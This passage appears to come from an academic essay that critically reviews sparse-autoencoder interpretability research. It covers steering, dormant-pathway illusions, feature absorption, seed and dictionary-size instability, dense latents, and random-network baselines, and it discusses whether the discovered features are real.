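The two results are compatible. *AxBench* shows that a typical latent with an automatic label steers badly, and Jørgensen and Hansen show that some well-chosen latents steer well. A poor score may therefore be due to the label or the choice of latent, and is weak evidence about whether the network represents the concept. Other methods also steer successfully, so steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Anyone who infers from Golden Gate Claude that *this* column is Claude's concept of the bridge would have to explain why a quite different direction might steer better.

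Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering "controlled damage", and the damage makes it less useful in products. They think steering can still reassure researchers that a label is the correct one. That depends on whether the damaged model works the same way as the undamaged one.

### A pathway that no input reaches

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. It studied interventions that take the part of an activation lying along one direction in one run of a model and copy it into another run. For example, a researcher might copy that part from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and see whether the model outputs "Paris".

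Suppose the activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every input, but setting it to 1 would make the model answer "Paris".

Now the researcher tries the diagonal direction, (1, 1) divided by √2. The two activations lie √2 apart along it, so copying the Eiffel Tower's value adds (1, 1) to the Colosseum's activation:

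(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the model outputs "Paris". This happens because the diagonal combines a number that differs between the inputs with a number that can affect the answer, so it only looks as if the researcher has found where the model stores the location. If the researcher copies the *whole* activation, the result is (1, 0). The second number is still 0, so the answer doesn't change.

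Makelov and colleagues call the unused route a dormant pathway, and they found the same effect in a real language model. The model had to fill in the right name to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), copying the activation along one direction in a layer of neurons reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the layer's whole activation increased it by 8%.

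Zhengxuan Wu, first author of *AxBench*, and other colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. Makelov and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the mathematics also fits another description, in which the layer contains two patterns that both carry the information and normally cancel each other out, and the intervention separates them. They thought this unlikely, because almost every layer of neurons between two communicating parts of a model would then have to contain such a pair.

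Comparing the result with the effect of copying the whole activation doesn't fully settle whether a direction is genuine either. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than the whole activation.

Bhaskar's idea of causal powers helps to separate having a power from using it. The dormant pathway is in the weights, so the network has the power to say "Paris" when the second number is 1, and a researcher who reports this has discovered something about the network. The intervention is misleading only if the researcher also claims that the network uses this power to answer ordinary questions, which it can't, since no input ever triggers the power.

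Golden Gate Claude is less exposed to this problem in some respects. Makelov and colleagues were mainly worried about methods that search for a direction that has the desired effect, whereas SAEs are trained without regard to the model's output. They also thought interventions on the residual stream, where the bridge latent is, are less prone to the illusion. But the risk returns when researchers select latents by how well they steer.

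The strength of the push is a separate concern. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common methods produce activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Even replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction of it had this effect. They also give a geometrical argument. If all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

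Moving activations outside their natural range is sometimes harmless, for example when the difference doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" when it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways the researcher hasn't tested for. Whether it does harm depends on what the researcher is claiming, since a change that doesn't affect the output may still mislead someone studying the next layer. Grant and colleagues also adjusted one method to keep its activations closer to the natural range without losing accuracy.

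*Whose Effect Is It?* notes that staying within the normal scale does not fully guard against unnatural activations. In the Colosseum example, the altered activation (0, 1) is exactly as long as the natural ones, but its direction is unnatural.

Clamping set the bridge latent to ten times its recorded maximum, far outside its normal range. The behaviour was abnormal too, since Claude doesn't usually claim to be the bridge after reading about it. The clamped model may have been exaggerating something it always does or doing something new, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which.

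### What successful steering establishes

Some steering results are harder to dismiss than Claude's repeated references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that was active on computer functions that add numbers, including those that did so only by calling another function. They showed Claude a function that multiplies its inputs and asked for its output on 1 and 2. Normally Claude answered 2. With the addition latent clamped to five times its maximum, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. General damage to the model would be unlikely to make it add the inputs correctly, so the later layers must respond to this latent's direction in a way related to addition.

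Removing a latent that is already active is a better way to test whether a model relies on a direction in ordinary use. The team gave Claude the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", and compared "sad" with "happy" as the next word. They set each active latent to zero in turn. The two that mattered most for "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. This experiment also changes the activation, but it starts from what the model was already doing and doesn't require a value ten times the recorded maximum.

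Clamping shows that adding a large amount of one decoder column makes Claude's later layers produce talk of the Golden Gate Bridge, though nobody trained them to do this. The experiment doesn't show that Claude has no other direction for the bridge, or that it uses this one in the same way when it reads a guidebook. It also can't correct the label for the latent's weak activations, because those depend on the encoder. "Golden Gate Bridge" may therefore describe the column's effect on Claude better than it describes what activates the latent.

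## First-letter features and dictionaries that disagree

First letters are a good way to check how reliably a latent tracks what its label describes, because there is less room for disagreement about whether a word starts with S than about whether a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found latents that seemed to detect words starting with S but stayed inactive on some of them. Other researchers have found that two dictionaries for the same layer can contain quite different latents. Both findings make it harder to say which latents, if any, correspond to something in the network.

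### A latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. They prompted the model with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked for the first letter of a new word. They recorded the activation at that word and trained a linear probe for each letter. For each probe, they looked for the latent whose encoder weights pointed in the most similar direction, and usually one or two latents stood out.

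None of the dictionaries identified first letters as well as the probes did. In the sparsest dictionaries, a letter's latent was rarely active on words starting with other letters, but it was also inactive on many words starting with its own. In the least sparse, it was active on most of the words starting with its letter, along with many that didn't.

Latent 6510 in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words starting with S. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means being active on every S word and nothing else. But it was inactive on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085 was active instead, and it responded only to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

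Latent 1085's decoder column was weakly aligned with the probe's direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on other S words, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 did on those words.

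The researchers then set latent 1085 to zero, which sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. No other latent had a comparable effect. The effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment after removing the probe's direction from the latent's column. So the activation did carry the information that "short" starts with S, and the model used it, which means the gap was in the dictionary.

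Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption*, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one's direction. They counted a word as a case of absorption if a probe classified it correctly, all the main latents for its letter were inactive, and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that meet this test. If a probe recognised 1,000 S words and 30 of them met the test, the rate would be 3%.

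The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries and varied a lot between letters. Absorption occurred in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds of public ones and some it trained on Llama and Qwen models. The team's measure probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents share the absorbed direction.

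Absorption may also explain why steering worked unevenly. The team tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

### Why training prefers the gap

Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length 1, with s for "starts with S" and t for "short", and suppose the activation for "short" is s + t. A dictionary with the columns s and t can rebuild this activation by giving each latent the value 1, which makes the sparsity penalty 1 + 1 = 2.

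Another dictionary keeps the column s but replaces t with a column pointing along s + t. Since columns have length 1, this one is (s + t)/√2, and its latent needs the value √2, or about 1.414. The reconstruction is just as good, and the sparsity penalty is only 1.414 if the "starts with S" latent stays at zero. If the activation for other S words is just s, their penalty is 1 in both dictionaries. The second dictionary therefore has a lower total penalty, so training pushes toward it despite the gap.

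The reduction in the penalty depends on "short" always starting with S. If t sometimes occurred without s, the second dictionary would have to rebuild t by subtracting s from a multiple of the combined column, which is impossible because latents can't be negative. Training favors absorption even more strongly in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, because their penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values. Absorption lowers their penalty for "short" from 2 to 1.

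Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial activations made from four known directions. When the four occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general direction into the specific one. The correct dictionary was known in advance, but training still produced one with a gap.

Designers may be able to reduce the problem. *C²R* (2026) attributes it to objectives that measure sparsity separately for each input, and reports less absorption with a revised objective. But Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, still found absorption in current SAEs for image models.

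### Changing the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, which shouldn't matter much if a dictionary listed what is in the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched latents between the two SAEs and counted a match as shared if both the encoder weights and the decoder columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

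SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, shared only 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The team then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in each of the nine still had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training.

Latents without a counterpart had worse labels on average, but some had very good ones. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for identifying the texts where the latent was active. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different label. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features a model really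 uses. They attributed the differences to the many local minima in the SAE's loss, since training can settle in a different one each time.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison with 96 SAEs of 16,384 latents each, trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and dictionary size and compared only decoder columns. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

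The result also depended on the SAE's design. The table compares three designs at similar sparsity. TopK keeps only the k largest latents, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold for becoming active.

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
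| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable design was also the least accurate. More training didn't remove the instability, since about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Their labels tended to describe word fragments or punctuation, while the labels of stable latents more often described phrases or groups of related meanings.

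### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers also have to choose how many latents to train. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed *splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Chanin and colleagues, for example, found one latent that was active on words starting with "L" and another that was active on words starting with "l". This is harmless if the researcher notices it, because the two latents together still cover the letter. But when a word is absorbed, none of the latents that seem to be about its first letter are active on it.

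Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size of SAE gives a "canonical" dictionary, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (its latents can't be broken down further). They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on GPT-2 and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

Adding some of these latents to the smaller dictionary improved its reconstruction, so they had captured something it lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Other latents repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained, so adding them made the reconstruction worse, but they could replace similar latents there.

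Some of the replacements resembled several latents from the smaller dictionary at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, but a blue square then activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The arithmetic is the same as for "short", with a penalty of 1.414 instead of 2, although here neither property implies the other. Once the latents cover every combination, the dictionary no longer needs a separate one for blue.

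To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, the team trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of the first. This "meta-SAE" split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts with labels such as "Science & Scientists", "Famous People", "German" and "Words starting with a capital E". The last part looks very much like an absorbed first-letter feature.

The team concluded that larger dictionaries are often less atomic, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. Their evidence that one dictionary's latents can be built from another's is good, but it doesn't show that the parts are more basic in the network. The meta-SAE is another SAE, with its own size and sparsity, and it explained only 55% of the variance in the columns. To show that GPT-2 represents Einstein as a famous German scientist, researchers would need evidence that its later layers respond to those parts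 separately.

### Samples from a larger stock

The disagreement might mean that latents are artefacts of SAE training, or that each dictionary contains only part of a larger set of real features, just as two short English dictionaries contain different words. The good labels on some unshared latents fit the second explanation, as does the "make sure" latent.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest argument for it in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds each activation from a few "atoms" out of a very large number, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough to identify which atoms are in an activation. If the atoms also occur in every combination and with varied strengths, any other dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly needs at least as many active latents as the dictionary of atoms. If it has fewer latents overall, it needs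 twice as many active ones on some inputs.

The varied strengths rule out the blue-square dictionary. A single column is enough if every blue square is equally blue and equally square, but it can't represent both amounts if they vary independently. Chanin and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the strength of the general direction in their artificial data. The general latent, which had been inactive on the absorbed cases, became weakly active to correct the reconstruction. How far the theorem applies to a real network therefore depends on how much the strengths of its features vary.

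Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom and don't rebuild activations exactly. Peng and colleagues proved that such a dictionary, with suitable sparsity, should still recover the most common atoms, and more of them as it grows. By analogy, someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day could invent one word for both, but would then need an awkward phrase for a tree in a field. Separate words are more useful, so people with different surroundings should end up with many of the same words.

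This gave the team predictions to test on embedding models from the Gemini and Nemotron families, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. The team trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the columns in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in all five larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their columns. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which activations vary most, never exceeded 15%.

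They also found that as the dictionaries grew, the best latent for a general feature, texts beginning with "a", first became worse and then improved. When the team allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, this dip disappeared. Some of the splitting that researchers have attributed to dictionary size may therefore come from making the dictionaries too sparse.

These results make it hard to dismiss latents as artefacts in general. However, 30% of the columns in the smaller dictionaries have no lasting match, and embedding models may differ from models that write text. The theory is also weaker for cases like "short", where one feature always comes with another. Peng and colleagues show that a large enough dictionary should then recover *when* each feature is active, but that more than one direction for the specific feature works equally well. If they are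 right, researchers could establish which words activate the feature for "short" even though it has no unique direction.

### Latents that are active too often

Some latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and a few on about half. Since SAEs are supposed to be sparse, researchers suspected that these "dense" latents were training faults, and some added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this suspicion on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B.

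They removed from the activations everything that lay along the columns of an SAE's dense latents, then trained a new SAE on what was left. If training itself produced dense latents, the new SAE should have had plenty, but it had very few. As a control, they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, and dense latents appeared as before. Something in the activations therefore caused the dense latents.

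Many of the dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite columns. Each pair represents a single quantity that can be positive or negative. A fifth of the dense latents in this layer raised or lowered the chance that the *next* token would start with a particular letter. One pair tracked the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction, and removing the pair reduced that uncertainty.

Here researchers had mistaken a property of the network for a fault in their instrument. The experiment is convincing because it changed the activations and kept the training method the same. Penalizing dense latents would have removed them without showing where they came from.

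It doesn't vindicate every dense latent, however. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of them and suspect that some are jumbles of sparser features. They also note that the latents may cover the right region of the activation space without matching the directions the model uses. The network has something dense there, but the dictionary may divide it up wrongly.

### Does a real feature have to recur?

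Paulo and Belrose's results suggest a cautious rule: count a latent as a discovery only if it recurs when somebody retrains the SAE. The rule is useful for deciding which latents to trust, but it fails as a test of what exists, because it can accept latents that correspond to nothing real in the model and reject latents that do.

A feature can be real without recurring across SAEs trained with different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 directions almost every time, but found each of the 20 only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 were as real as the rest, since the researchers had put them there. The SAEs recovered the plane, but different seeds gave different axes within it.

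They found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The unstable latents rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. Whether that region contains particular features depends on how the later layers use it. If they respond to certain directions within the region, those directions are features that the SAEs have failed to identify. If they respond only to the region as a whole, no single axis is the right one. Training SAEs with more seeds can't settle this, because it is a question about the network.

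Recurrence isn't sufficient either. Every SAE with the same kind of objective can lower its sparsity penalty by leaving "short" out of its "starts with S" latent, so we should expect the gap to recur along with the latent. Similarly, ten balances from the same faulty batch will give the same wrong weight for a cup of mercury. Agreement is better evidence when the instruments are likely to make different mistakes, and two SAEs that differ only in their seed make mostly the same ones. The probe was more informative about "short" because it had no sparsity penalty.

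The designs in the earlier table also show why recurrence can't define which latents are real. Switching from TopK to ReLU raises the share of stable latents from 52% to 81% without changing anything in GPT-2. Counting only stable latents as real would repeat the epistemic fallacy, because what GPT-2 contains would then depend partly on the choice of SAE.

The case for a latent is stronger when it combines recurrence with evidence from the network. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it is enough to produce the concept, and whether it affects anything else. They also advise presenting a dictionary as one of several valid approximate decompositions. This seems right for dictionaries as a whole, but we needn't doubt everything in them equally. There is good evidence that Gemma uses a "starts with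 S" direction when it spells "short", even though the latent that led researchers to that direction was unreliable.

Barez and colleagues also describe a more drastic way to get a unique dictionary. Researchers can fine-tune the language model together with its SAE, while keeping the decoder columns close to perpendicular, so that each activation has only one decomposition. In Bhaskar's terms this is causal interdependence, because the researchers change the object to suit their method of studying it. The resulting dictionary may describe the fine-tuned model very well, but it can't show whether the original model had a unique decomposition.

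## Untrained networks that yield interpretable features

The dictionaries that missed "short" were trained on a language model that could spell it, whereas a network with random weights can't spell or do anything else with text. If an SAE trained on such a network also has latents with good labels, a good label alone is no evidence that a network has learned a concept.

### Pythia with random weights

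Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model with random numbers in place of every weight, matching the mean and variance of each trained table of weights
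- the same, except that the *embeddings*, the tables that turn tokens into activations and back, kept their trained values
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word looked different each time

Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each label to judge whether the latent was really active on the tokens marked in sample texts. The scores work like the detection scores in *AxBench*, so guessing gives 0.5.

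In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

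Individual latents from the 6.9-billion-parameter model show what the averages hide. The random network in this table kept its trained embeddings.

| Network | Layer | What the latent seems to respond to | Label score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16 | The word "record" | 0.969 | 0.001 |
| Trained | 16 | House numbers in European addresses | 0.957 | 0.414 |
| Trained | 28 | Part of "Procter", in "Procter & Gamble" | 0.713 | 0.423 |
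| Control | 16 | No clear pattern | 0.472 | 0.583 |

Entropy, in the last column, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. It is zero when all of a latent's activity falls on one token, and grows as the activity spreads over more tokens. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, because most of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues also found that latents in random networks had less accurate labels when their activity was more spread out. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

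A label for a latent that responds to "record" is easy to write and check. The label for the Procter latent mentioned only short fragments of words, so the labelling model had missed a fairly obvious pattern. Comparing average scores is therefore unfair, because one set of latents is easier to label than the other.

A label can also include a concept that the latent lacks. In layer 20 of a network with no trained weights, one latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label described people or entities with authority over something. The idea of authority came entirely from the labelling model, so treating the label as read directly from the network would be a clear case of the ontic fallacy.

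### Structure that passes through

Random networks yield nameable latents partly because text is already sparse. Any short passage leaves out nearly all the words in the language. Suppose an activation x is built from a list z that says which few things are present, using a table of directions D, so that x = Dz. A layer that multiplies x by a table of random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The layer changes the directions but not the list z. For example, let "record" be (1, 0), "papers" be (0, 1), and W have the rows (2, −1) and (1, 3). After the layer, "record" is (2, 1) and "papers" is (−1, 3). An SAE can learn these two directions as easily as the original ones.

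Real layers also contain non-linear steps. In small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues found that a random network with such a step produced sparse-looking outputs even when its inputs had no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore add apparent structure of their own as well as pass on structure from the text. The team did not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

This gives defenders of SAEs a good reply. The SAE did not invent the "record" latent, because the random network maps that word to a consistent direction whether or not anyone trains a dictionary on it. The control also supports them. When the same word was represented differently each time, the labelling model could not identify a pattern to label, so its labels do depend on regularities in the activations.

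By Bhaskar's standard, the pattern for "record" is an intransitive object, but it isn't a learned concept. It also fails one of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for representing a property, that the network should do worse at its task without the pattern. A random network predicts the next word terribly with or without the pattern, so its later layers aren't using the pattern to perform the task.

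Language may be an unusually easy case for a random network. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A rare word often has a distinct meaning, whereas a useful chess idea such as a knight fork need not appear so directly in the data.

Zhong and Andreas, in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, left the inner weights of transformers random and trained only the embeddings, and the models still learned some algorithmic tasks. Training can sometimes make use of structure that was already in the random network. A pattern that appears in both a trained and a random network might therefore be useful to the trained one, even though training may not have produced it.

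### Random parts in the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the language model. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, built from about 20 active features out of 3,200. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity, then checked how many of the true feature directions appeared among the decoder columns.

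When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of which were among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The feature frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose partly account for the gap between the 71% of variance explained and the 7 to 9% of features found. The most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by recovering just those. The results are more damaging in their simpler test, where every feature is equally common. The same three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 features, so it must have rebuilt the activations almost entirely from wrong directions. TopK found 99.9%, so the failure doesn't affect every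 design.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the team therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines, each of which learns only part of what an SAE normally learns:

- The *frozen decoder* has random columns that never change. Its encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random columns and a trainable encoder. The columns can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
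- The *frozen encoder* has random weights for deciding what each latent responds to. It learns only how strong the response must be before the latent becomes active, and what the decoder then adds.

One test finds the single latent that best identifies a property of a text, such as its language or topic, and measures its accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. Another test swaps latents to edit a fact. For example, an edit might aim to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it leaves everything else unchanged.

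| SAE (BatchTopK, 160 active latents) | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results as 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, with the baseline first in each pair. Each baseline figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that test. The table shows that the best baseline for probing scored 0.554 at causal editing. This is a poor result, because an edit that changed nothing would average 0.5, with 0 on one part of the test and full marks on the other.

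To produce the interpretability scores, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each latent and used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and both frozen-decoder baselines train their encoders on the activations of a real language model, so the score measures a part of them that is trained. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The near tie therefore shows that a good label is no evidence for a latent's decoder column, but not that labels would fit random patterns of activity equally well.

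The soft-frozen columns are also less random than their name suggests. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. With 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a given random starting direction. A column can therefore turn a long way towards a feature, even though the team correctly calculated that there is almost no chance of any column being free to match it exactly. When the team raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to a perpendicular direction to about 0.31, causal editing fell to 0.681 and probing to 0.637.

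Even so, these scores are uncomfortably good for dictionaries with such restrictions. Selection partly explains them, since the best of 73,728 latents may track a topic by luck, and the editing test also trains a mask to select which latents to swap. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the restricted dictionaries in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better in only 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and don't conclude that SAEs find nothing. Their baselines give researchers a score to beat, which makes a high SAE score more informative.

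### Searching for a direction that works

Interventions are supposed to give better evidence than labels, but they face the same problem when researchers search for the direction to intervene on. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the best-known method of this kind, *distributed alignment search* (DAS). It starts from an algorithm that the network might be using and looks for a place where the network stores one of the algorithm's intermediate results.

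Suppose a network can work out (x + y) × z, and a researcher thinks that one layer stores the sum x + y. The search goes as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a "base" question, (1 + 4) × 3 = 15, and a "source" question, (5 + 2) × 6 = 42. If the layer stores the sum, moving the source's sum into the base should give 7 × 3 = 21.
2. The network runs on both questions, and the researcher records the layer's activations, b for the base and s for the source.
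3. A table R holds one or more directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Rb gives the base's position along each direction, and Rs gives the source's.
4. The researcher moves the base to the source's position along these directions and leaves the rest of it alone:

b := b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

5. The network finishes its calculation from the new activation. If the answer isn't 21, training adjusts R to make 21 more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
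6. After many such pairs, the researcher tries R on new ones and counts how often the network gives the predicted answer.

Here Rᵀ turns a difference in positions back into an activation. With the single direction (0.6, 0.8), for example, b = (3, 4) lies at position 5 and s = (10, 0) at position 6. The difference is 1, so the new activation is (3, 4) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8).

A random network can look as if it had learned something in step 5, because the researcher supplies the right answers and R may contain thousands of adjustable numbers. Different questions still produce different activations in a random network, so the information needed to tell them apart is available. The search only has to find directions that happen to push the output the right way, possibly through a pathway that no ordinary input reaches. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues,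 2025) reports that such methods sometimes score above chance on random models.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS can only search for straight directions. Sutter and colleagues removed this limit by letting the search transform the activations with any reversible function, make the swap, and then transform them back. They proved that a perfect match then always exists between a network and *any* algorithm for the task it performs.

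The proof makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must give each input a different activation, so that no information is lost, and must have, for each possible output, some activation that can produce it. The algorithm's steps must fit into the network's layers in order. Finally, the network must already solve the task.

Roughly speaking, a complicated enough function can act as a codebook. Every input has its own activation, so the codebook can list which input each activation came from. Every output has at least one activation that produces it, so the codebook can also list an activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires after a swap. The algorithm's intermediate steps are then in the codebook, whether or not the network computes them. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

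They also tested how much of this a trained function could achieve in practice. In one task, a small network takes four items and decides whether both pairs contain matching items or both contain different items. The answer is yes for A A B B and A B C D, and no for A A B C. With linear maps, an algorithm that compares the items in each pair separately matched the early layers well and the third layer much less well, which seemed to show where the network kept the two comparisons. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly, so the results no longer pointed to a particular location. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% on a random network.

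The other main task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With non-linear maps, the match was close to 100% for random Pythia models of every size tested, including two sizes that never learned the task even after full training. The proof does not cover these results because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

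Even the non-linear maps stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first of the four items and does everything else in one step. The team thinks a more powerful map would have found a match.

One could allow only linear maps. These followed the progress of training more closely than non-linear maps did, and matched the 410-million-parameter Pythia well only once it had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the view that networks represent things linearly, but that they can't justify that conclusion formally. Even linear maps sometimes gave the predicted answer more often than the network answered the ordinary questions correctly, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Allowing only linear maps would also miss anything a network stores non-linearly.

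### Trying new cases

A better check is whether the match holds when the material changes. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and found that its accuracy was low on sentences with another set. The maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so testing on unseen sentences was not enough unless the names were also new. A map that had found where the network records the order of two names should work for Alice and Omar as well as for Juana and Kristi.

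A map that fails on new names has probably memorised the old ones, but the network may still track the order of names in a way that a better map would find. Researchers also can't test a map on new questions if they have trained it on every possible one, as they might want to in a task as small as modular addition.

Generalisation also does not distinguish what a network has learned from what was there at the start. The "record" latent from the random Pythia should respond to "record" in any text, because the regularity is real even though training did not produce it.

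### What the control refutes

Latents from a random network can also have labels that score well, even though the network has learned nothing, so a good score does not by itself show that a trained network has learned the concept. The trained network may still have learned it, and it would be the epistemic fallacy to conclude from a weak test that the network has no features.

Joshi and colleagues also cite the random-transformer result. They compare the difficulty to a familiar problem in statistics, where anyone who tests enough hypotheses on complicated data will find some that seem to hold.

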